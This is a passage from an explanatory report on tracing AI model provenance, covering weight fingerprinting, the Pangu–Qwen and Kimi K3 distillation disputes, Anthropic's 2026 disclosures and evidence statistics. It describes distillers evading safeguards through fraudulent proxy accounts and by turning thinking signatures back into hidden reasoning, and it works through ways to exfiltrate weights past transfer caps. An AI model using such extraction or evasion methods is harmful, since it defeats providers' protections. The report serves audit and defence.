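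These scores come without a null distribution, and the gap is not always so wide. All of Tang and colleagues' independent models scored above *REEF*'s threshold for unrelated models. One result that *REEF* counts as a success is also a problem for an auditor who wants to separate theft from distillation. FuseLLM has the weights of Llama 2 and learned from the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. *REEF* gave it a score of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and counted both as correctly identified sources. Those scores could reflect distillation or ordinary similarity, but not copied weights.

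*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied the same method to 34 models. The method ranked the correct source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. On LeaFBench, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 63% of related pairs. An activation fingerprint is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist possible sources, which the auditor can then check with a weight test.

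### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 showed that a similarity score is hard to interpret without a proper null hypothesis. On 30 June, Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

In the paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) reduce each attention matrix to a single number, its standard deviation. An attention matrix is a table of weights that helps determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Doing this for every layer gives a curve from the model's first layer to its last. They rescale the curves of two models and calculate the correlation between them. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations for the four kinds of attention matrix were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97,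 an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. Yoon and colleagues proposed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, that is, copied its layers into a larger mixture and trained the result further. As a precedent, they showed that an earlier Qwen mixture, which Alibaba had upcycled from a small model, still had curves similar to that model's.

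Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Huawei said it follows open-source licences and marks such code clearly. The notice shows that Huawei reused some code, but it is weak evidence on whether Huawei copied the weights.

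Commenters on Chinese forums reasonably objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish a common origin. If the standard deviations in two unrelated models both grow from layer to layer, they can correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.98. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a few dozen layers provide far fewer than a few dozen independent comparisons. Models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, not far below the score for Pangu.

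However, the method is better than this criticism suggests. On LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein found that it caught 99% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The Pangu score is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't a p-value for this pair, because the pair stood out among the 66 possible pairs of 12 models. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can run a test that compares individual hidden units or embeddings, which would give much stronger evidence either way.

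The public had little other evidence to judge by. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. A conclusive match would have contradicted Huawei's statement that it trained Pangu from scratch, but it would not have shown theft, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B for others to build on.

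### What a thief can do with stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune them and use the result as a product. If the thief publishes the new weights, the owner can run an independence test, which will probably be decisive. If the thief only offers the model through an online service, the owner can still use the training-order test.

The thief can also keep the stolen model private and distill it into a new model. The new model starts from its own random weights, so a weight test will correctly show that its weights were not copied. Even if the owner tests every model on the market and finds no copied weights, the original weights may still have been stolen.

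A private teacher is also more useful to the thief than one behind a commercial interface. The thief can collect complete reasoning traces and the full probabilities for every token, with no account to lose and no limit on requests. The owner's logs will contain no record of these requests. Providers usually add a watermark in the software that selects each token. The thief does not have to run that software, so the student may have no watermark.

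| What happened | Weight test on the released model | Likelihood test for the teacher's text | Provider's request logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fine-tuned the stolen weights | Positive | Probably positive | No trace |
| A thief trained a new student on the stolen model's output | Negative | May be positive | No trace |
| A distiller collected answers through accounts | Negative | May be positive | Many requests |

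The second and third cases are hard to tell apart from the student alone. One possible clue is a secret question with a fixed reply, planted in the teacher. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, student models picked up such hidden rules mainly from the teacher's full probabilities, so if a student with unrelated weights gives the secret reply, its developer may have had access to more than the teacher's text. Nobody has yet shown that this works as a test for theft. A lack of requests from the developer in the owner's logs is also weak evidence, since the developer could have bought transcripts from somebody else. The owner therefore has to look for a breach mainly in its own records of who opened the weight files and what left its network.

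### A terabyte of text and a terabyte of weights

Large-scale distillation can involve as much data as stealing a model. If 151 million exchanges, a total from a provider's access records, average 2,000 tokens each, they contain 302 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, which is typical for English, the text takes up 1.2 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

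The comparison is rough. At 500 tokens per exchange, the text would shrink to 0.3 terabytes, and at 10,000 it would grow to 6. Developers often store weights at two bytes each, which doubles the size of the weight file, and Toner estimated several terabytes for a leading model. Ordinary compression would reduce the text to perhaps a third of its size but would shrink the weights much less.

A weight file and a set of the model's answers can be similar in size but differ in value. The weights contain everything the model can do, including what nobody has thought to ask it, while the answers are a sample of its behaviour on particular prompts. But a thief has to get nearly all of the weights out, because half of a weight file is close to useless, whereas a distiller can stop at any time, because even half of the answers are good training data.

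A limit on bulk transfers protects weights but not outputs. Suppose a group of servers generates 10,000 tokens a second for customers, which is only 40 kilobytes a second. If the provider caps the group's outgoing traffic at twice that rate, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 289 days to remove one terabyte, which gives the provider time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025 for the systems that hold its weights.

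A distiller needs no spare capacity, because it collects answers that the limit has to let through. A provider with 100 such groups would generate 302 billion tokens in three and a half days of normal work. Collecting that many tokens over six months through thousands of accounts would make up about 2% of the traffic. The provider can cap each account or look for suspicious patterns, but lowering the cap on total traffic would cut off paying customers.

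Transfer limits also have gaps. A thief who controlled all 100 groups could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about three days, so the provider also has to cap the total or keep the groups separate. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the time but somewhat reduce the model's quality. A network limit also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

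### What weight-security levels cover

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and malicious employees |
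| 4 | The routine operations of the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those same states |

RAND's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and narrowing the interfaces through which other software can read them. The higher security levels call for much stricter isolation and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs.

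Weight-security measures make it harder to steal a model's weights, but a distiller doesn't have to get past them. A company could reach the highest security level and still sell its model's answers to a rival that uses false names. A confirmed case of distillation therefore doesn't prove that weight security is poor, nor does a high security level prove that nobody has copied the model's abilities. Defences against distillation are mostly commercial, such as checking who customers are, limiting what each account can collect and deciding how much of the model's output to show.

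### Hiding reasoning traces

Hiding reasoning traces is the most direct way to make a model's output less useful to distillers. A distiller can still ask the model to write its reasoning in the visible answer, but that takes extra effort, and repeating the instruction may make the accounts easier to detect.

The same choice makes later detection harder, since Rawat and colleagues' test failed on all of R1's known students when it scored only final answers. If a distiller gets around the restriction, only the provider will have the text required for the most sensitive test.

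A provider could reduce this drawback by saving a dated sample of its hidden traces and letting an independent auditor privately score the suspect model on them. The sample can be small, because Rawat and colleagues' test works with a few hundred prompts. A small sample is also safer to keep than a complete archive, which would be excellent training data and which the provider would have to guard as carefully as the weights.

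## Access records and the dispute over Kimi K3

When a rival collects answers through a provider's service, the provider has a record of it, even if the student model later shows no sign of having been trained on those answers. For each request, the provider can see the account, payment method, network address, time, and usually the text of the prompt and answer. An outside auditor normally sees none of this. Many of the public accusations made in 2026 rely on such records, as does part of the case against Moonshot over its model Kimi K3.

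### What a provider can see

A single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any customer might send that prompt, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data.

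The provider then has to find out who controls the accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. This suggests a single operator but doesn't identify it. To name the company, Anthropic relied on request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in a separate campaign, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

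Intermediaries make attribution harder. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there use proxy services that open accounts under false identities and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic reported that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed the whole pool to one company would exaggerate that company's share. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it separated the traffic.

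Some requests also show the sender's intent. Claude returns a "thinking signature", a coded reference to its raw reasoning, instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the traces, and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign, which is hard to explain innocently.

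Requests for programming help can provide evidence of training, which access records otherwise lack. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the extracted reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows this.

### Anthropic's three disclosures

Anthropic published its accusations in February and September 2026. On 10 June, it also wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carries a report by Reuters, which saw the letter. The main totals are minimums, except for the June number of accounts, which is slightly rounded up.

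| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 3,500 at the peak |
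| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 for forwarded requests |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not stated |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 |

Adding the two figures for Alibaba would count some exchanges twice, because both cover 1 May to 5 June. If the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million fell within the overlap, and the combined total is about 157 million rather than 180 million. The daily average rose from 640,000 exchanges in the June letter to 1.6 million in the September figure. Alibaba may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to it after writing the letter.

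The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and says that most of them cleaned text that had already been distilled. Over the same ten days, it counted 770,609 exchanges passing through a Zhipu program that cleaned up extracted reasoning. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers. Cleaning and grading could help a developer build a better model, but not every such exchange adds a new answer to the training data.

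The increase in DeepSeek's exchanges weakens one objection to Anthropic's February claims. Interconnects had called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 2,000 tokens each, the 12.1 million exchanges in July would come to about 24 billion tokens, more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. But DeepSeek can't have used text from July 2026 in any model it released before then.

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies in its September report. SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, so the requests came from other people's accounts. MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' exchanges with those models. That is plausible, but reselling access can also be a business in itself.

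### Requests forwarded to Claude

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. A service that does this can match Claude perfectly without training a model on Claude's text.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then forwarded only some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. An auditor who used such a tool might therefore have received answers from Claude, while a colleague who asked DeepSeek the same question without one would have received answers from DeepSeek's model. Xiaomi instead saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to make training data, but Anthropic found no sign that it showed customers Claude's answers.

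If the suspect model's weights are public, the auditor can run them privately and compare the outputs with those of the online service. A resemblance to Claude that appears only in the online service suggests that the service is forwarding prompts to Claude. The auditor can also send the service a prompt containing a long random string and ask Anthropic to search its records for the string. If Anthropic received the string within seconds of the auditor sending it, the service almost certainly forwarded the prompt.

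### The joint advisory

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made broader accusations on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

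The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI model development. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of queries a company made is only weak evidence of how much its models gained. Billions of tokens is also not an extraordinary amount compared with the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models the companies allegedly used and the skills they wanted, such as legal work and software engineering. The entries contain no request counts, account records or tests of the Chinese models. The agencies may have good reasons to protect their sources, but outsiders can do little to check the claims beyond comparing them with public facts.

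The agencies' dates for DeepSeek don't fit the models they list. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic at the end of September 2025. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list was available when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

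Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, so it could have trained V3.2 on text from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek couldn't have collected that text by mid-2025, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist yet. The agencies probably gave the wrong end date or combined several campaigns. Either mistake would make the list an unreliable guide to which teacher influenced which version, though the accusation may still be true.

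Another problem with the list for Moonshot is that it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights under a licence that lets others build on it, so using its outputs is not comparable to evading a ban on access to Claude. Without more detail, readers can't tell how much of the alleged distillation was unauthorized.

The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so the answers are less useful for training. Honest people could receive altered answers too, for example if Moonshot forwards a customer's question to Claude. The agencies also warn that distillers have advanced systems for detecting such countermeasures.

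Unlike a canary, an alteration that only makes the answers worse may weaken the student without leaving anything that an auditor could recognise.

### Kimi K3 and the White House accusation

CSET dates Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, but a Moonshot employee gives the date as 15 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Moonshot wrote that K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

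The table lists the main items in the dispute and how each bears on the three claims that accusers tend to merge.

| Item | That Moonshot queried Claude | That it trained K3 on the answers | That this explains K3's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3's strong results | No evidence | No evidence | Compatible, but weak |
| K3 calling itself Claude | Little evidence | Some support | No evidence |
| White House statement of 22 July | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
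| The "15 days" reply | Does not rule it out | Makes extensive use of Fable less likely | Makes a large effect of Fable less likely |
| Tests of K3's style | No evidence | Weak evidence against | No evidence |
| Anthropic's September report | Strong support | Some support | No direct evidence |
| The agencies' September claim about Fable | Asserted | Asserted | Not measured |

Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Moonshot could have beaten that forecast through better engineering or through distillation. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes K3 as somewhat brittle and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to do well on benchmarks.

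Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time. Brittleness in K3 would fit that prediction, but tuning a model to benchmarks can make it brittle even without distillation.

On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. In his post on X, he also said that the company had built a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed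 it.

### Fifteen days

Moonshot employee Randy Xian posted the best-known reply on X the next day. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The reply leaves out an earlier period of about three days in June when Fable was available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June, suspended it for all users on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored access on 1 July. A distiller could have started collecting answers on 9 June, 36 days before the K3 launch date Xian gives, and trained on them during the suspension.

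Distillers also don't need to train a whole model after the teacher comes out. They can fine-tune a base model they have already trained, and they can collect the answers quickly. Anthropic attributes about 860,000 exchanges a day to DeepSeek in July. At that rate, collecting answers to a million prompts, which Lambert describes as a typical fine-tuning set, would take about 28 hours. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day also suggests that a well-prepared distiller can move fast.

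Still, Xian has a point. Moonshot would have had little time for the long reinforcement learning that normally follows fine-tuning on a teacher's text, so the dates make it less likely that Fable accounts for much of K3's ability. They don't rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's text late in training.

Earlier private access seems unlikely. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small number of trusted partners. But the company says it has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The argument about dates applies only to Fable. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on answers from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

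### Doubts and denials

Several AI experts rejected the White House accusation in posts on X. Shen reports that they called it "political" and "reckless", pointed to the lack of evidence and argued that a model's outputs are not copyrighted. Others cited K3's technical innovations. The lack of evidence was a fair objection in July. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, but a company can break a provider's terms of service without infringing copyright. K3's innovations don't rule out distillation, because a developer can combine original engineering with a rival's text.

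According to CSET, the general denial by China's Ministry of Commerce was the Chinese government's first direct response to the claims about K3. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had similarly called the White House's earlier accusations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote his statement in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article about the June letter in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times or to Reuters when they published their stories.

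Chen and Zhang also interviewed Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused, in September. Tian called distillation a widely used technique, said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". They add that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had trained Claude on their books without permission.

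Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, which is a good reason to want an independent check of its records. The settlement makes its complaint about other companies' data practices look less principled, but is irrelevant to whether Alibaba or Moonshot queried Claude. The Chinese replies don't dispute particular accounts or requests, but Anthropic has not published any.

### Tests of K3 itself

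Users' reports that K3 called itself Claude are weak evidence of distillation, because models can pick up a rival's name from the web. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once when asked who they were without a system prompt. But the median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers, so a model that often gives the same wrong name is unusual. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, also introduced itself as Claude.

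*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes the most detailed published test of K3's identity. On 17 July, with no system prompt, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs and Kimi in the other six. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 69%. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi every time, and they found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers. An audit that began that day would have missed the behaviour. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed its service.

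*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a distilled model may still identify as Claude even if the distiller deletes the name "Claude" from the training data. The open model OLMo-3-32B identified as GPT 70.5% of the time after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers with the names removed, and 45.5% of the time after fine-tuning on human-written answers. A claim to be GPT from this model would therefore multiply the odds of distillation by only about 1.5. Several newer models also became more likely to identify as Claude after training on Claude's answers.

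Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a separate test of K3 at about the same time. K3 claimed to be Claude, mostly in response to a single phrasing of the question, while Qwen and GPT models never did in 48 samples each. When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's reply and let the model continue, it produced dated identifiers such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, which real Claude models never give when describing themselves. K3 therefore probably didn't learn these identifiers from Claude's descriptions of itself. Programmers write them in code that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them from saved requests or public software.

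Forwarding could also explain why K3 appeared to call itself Claude. If Moonshot's service had sent some of the questions to Claude, the answer "Claude" would have been correct. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests over ten days but doesn't say when those days were, so its report neither confirms nor rules this out. But the researchers' other results suggest that most of their questions reached a model that writes differently from Claude.

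One study compared the style of Kimi K3's answers with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and GPT-5.2's in scenarios that rewarded the models for lying. The study also repeated the scenarios after telling K3 that it was Claude.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | K3 | K3 told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
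| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 48% |
| An em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 92% |

K3 used Claude's typical preface far less often than Claude did, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's. Telling it that it was Claude hardly changed its style. By contrast, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 normally used the preface in 12% of its answers, and in 42% when told it was Claude. The researchers conclude that any Claude text in K3's training data had blended into its ordinary assistant character instead of forming a separate one.

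K3 was also as honest as the two American models, lying in at most 1% of 120 trials under each instruction. This does not point to Claude in particular, because GPT-5.2 was almost as honest. Greenblatt found that K3 resembled Claude in how it discussed its values, while its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models.

These results are weak evidence against heavy training on Claude's conversations. The researchers picked the phrases by hand and compared K3 with a Sonnet model, but the alleged teachers were Opus and Fable. They also tested conversation, while Moonshot's alleged campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. A student model could learn to repair software from Claude without learning how Claude starts an honest answer.

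Nobody appears to have published a likelihood test of K3 against Claude's text. Auditors could compute K3's token probabilities if Moonshot published the weights, which it was expected to do by 27 July. They would still need a closely related earlier version for comparison, and only Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning traces.

### The September claims about K3

Anthropic's September report provides the strongest evidence that Moonshot queried Claude. In it, Anthropic also says that Moonshot built software to extract Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges and trained its models on the results. Anthropic names three versions of Qwen that Alibaba trained this way, but it doesn't name K3 or any other Kimi model. The 23 million exchanges run to the end of July, about two weeks after K3's release. If Moonshot sent them at a steady rate, about 19 million came early enough to have contributed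 to K3 at launch.

The three US agencies are more specific. They say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable to train K3, but they don't say how much, when, or how they know the data went into K3.

Anthropic should have the best records of who queried Fable, yet the only Fable case in its report concerns Zhipu. Zhipu tried to extract the model's cybersecurity skills, gave up because Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The lack of a Fable case involving Moonshot doesn't contradict the agencies, since Anthropic describes its cases as examples, and Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many of Moonshot's requests went to Fable, and how many of those came before K3's release.

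## Combining the evidence and limiting false accusations

In a dispute like the one over Kimi K3, an auditor may have request logs, a likelihood score and some odd phrases that all seem to point to the same teacher. The strength of the combined evidence depends on which other explanations would have produced the same results.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes good conditions for an audit, in which the teacher's owner watermarks all of the teacher's text, plants random strings only in answers to suspected accounts, and keeps logs. It also assumes that the auditor has the suspect model's weights and a suitable earlier version of that model. The table omits similar answers and similar internal representations because every explanation predicts them.

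| Explanation | Likelihood test for the teacher's text | Watermark test | Planted random string | Weight test | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training on similar data | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | No campaign |
| Teacher's text collected from the web | May be positive | May be positive | Negative, unless the string leaked | Negative | No campaign |
| A third model taught both | May be positive | Negative | Negative | Negative | No campaign |
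| Direct distillation | Probably positive | Probably positive | Probably positive | Negative | Many requests |
| Distillation from rewritten text | Weaker | Weaker | Depends on the rewriting | Negative | Many requests |
| Copied weights | Probably positive | Probably negative | Probably negative | Positive | No campaign |
| Service forwards requests to the teacher | Positive only through the service | Positive only through the service | Possible only through the service | Negative | The auditor's own questions |

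A watermark can tell direct distillation apart from training on a shared third teacher, because the third model's text would not favour the tokens chosen by the named teacher's key. This fails if the third model learned from the named teacher and passed on some of the bias. A likelihood test can also help, but only if the auditor includes the third model among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues do not resolve the common case where one model writes the training text and another rewrites it. Their method might identify either model or neither.

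To rule out web contamination, the auditor should compare the suspected model with its own finished base model, which for DeepSeek's R1 would be V3. Whatever the base model learned from the teacher's text on the web then largely cancels out. Any remaining resemblance to the teacher would have to come from later training, though developers sometimes add web text at that stage too. If the model has learned a random string that the owner gave only to suspected accounts, that is better evidence, since ordinary web pages would not contain it.

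The auditor needs logs, invoices or the developer's own records to determine whether the developer queried the teacher, bought the transcripts or downloaded them from a public collection, because no test of the model can show this.

### How common distillation is

Suppose a test catches 95% of the models distilled from a named teacher and wrongly flags 2% of all other models. The table shows the results when an auditor applies it to 10,000 models.

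| | If one model in 100 is distilled | If one model in ten is distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | 100 | 1,000 |
| Distilled models that the test flags | 95 | 950 |
| Other models | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Other models that the test flags | 198 | 180 |
| Share of flagged models that are distilled | 95/293, or 32% | 950/1,130, or 84% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but a flagged model was probably not distilled in one and probably was in the other. Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the same test result could be enough to win one case but not the other.

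The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a result without assuming how common distillation is:

likelihood ratio = P(result if distilled) / P(result if not distilled)

The likelihood ratio for a positive result here is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. The auditor multiplies the odds before the test by this number to get the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 99 become 47.5 to 99, which is a probability of 32%.

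A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.98, so it cuts the odds of distillation about twentyfold. Real tests often miss a larger share of distilled models. If a test misses 45% of them and never flags a model that wasn't distilled, a negative result has a ratio of 0.45 and only about halves the odds.

Nobody knows what share of models learned from any given teacher, so an auditor has to set the starting odds partly by judgment. The odds should be higher for a developer whose accounts sent the teacher millions of requests than for one the auditor picked from a leaderboard. But an auditor who uses the request logs to set the starting odds can't count them again as separate evidence.

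The 2% false positive rate also depends on which innocent models the researchers tested. Suppose they measured it on models with no connection to the teacher, but many of the models under audit had learned from a third model that resembles the teacher. If the test wrongly flags 20% of those, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.75, and the 84% in the table falls to 35%.

### Why related results don't multiply

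An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of two tests only if their results are independent among distilled models and also among innocent ones. Two likelihood tests, one with mathematical questions and one with programming questions, would probably fail this condition, because text from a third teacher that causes a false alarm on one may well cause a false alarm on the other.

Suppose both tests have the error rates above, and both flag the suspect. Multiplying 47.5 by 47.5 gives about 2,256, which turns starting odds of 1 to 99 into a probability of 96%. But suppose that, among models the mathematical test flags, the programming test also flags 98% of the distilled ones and half of the innocent ones. The second result then has a ratio of 0.98/0.50, or 1.96. The combined ratio falls to about 93, and the probability to 48%.

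Combining pieces of evidence helps more when they have different likely causes of error. A watermark test depends on a secret random key, a weight test on the model's random starting point, and logs on the provider's record-keeping. But a watermark and a planted string can both mislead an auditor for the same reason if the marked answers leaked.

The auditor can avoid guessing how closely the tests are related by running them all on a set of comparison models and ranking the suspect's total score among theirs. Chen and Du do this with the results of 500 questions. They also score each comparison model against only the others in its group, so that a model's own results don't affect the standard it is scored against.

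### Many teachers, many prompts

Running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm. If an auditor tests an innocent model against ten possible teachers, each time with a 2% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

if the tests err independently. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and it works even if the tests are related. It can also make a small study useless. With 50 comparison models, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.02, which becomes 0.2 after correction for ten teachers. To reach 0.05, the auditor would need 199 comparison models.

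Rawat and colleagues apply no such correction when they test a teacher named beforehand, because they did not pick it for its high score. An accuser who names one teacher before seeing any results therefore needs less evidence than one who searches for the best match. This advantage disappears if the accuser tests ten teachers and reports only one.

The same problem arises when an auditor tries several sets of prompts or several settings. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) shows how much a setting can matter in a related test, which checks whether a model given the beginning of a benchmark problem completes the rest word for word. One Qwen model completed 8.8% of the problems exactly when shown 60% of each problem, and 25.4% when shown 80%. Much of that rise may be spurious, because at 80% seven models also completed 6.2% of problems from a 2026 contest that none of them could have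 seen. At 60%, they completed none of those problems.

An auditor who chose the setting after seeing both results could have nearly tripled the apparent evidence. Anand wrote down four predictions before the main experiment and reported the results of all four, including the one that failed.

### Tangled ancestry

All these calculations need comparison models that did not learn from the teacher, which are hard to find. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the origins of four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, DR Tulu, SmolLM3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Their system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read papers, model descriptions and code, and repeats the search for every model and dataset it finds. It recovered 1,060 dependencies that another AI model confirmed from the documents, and some chains of dependencies were eight links long.

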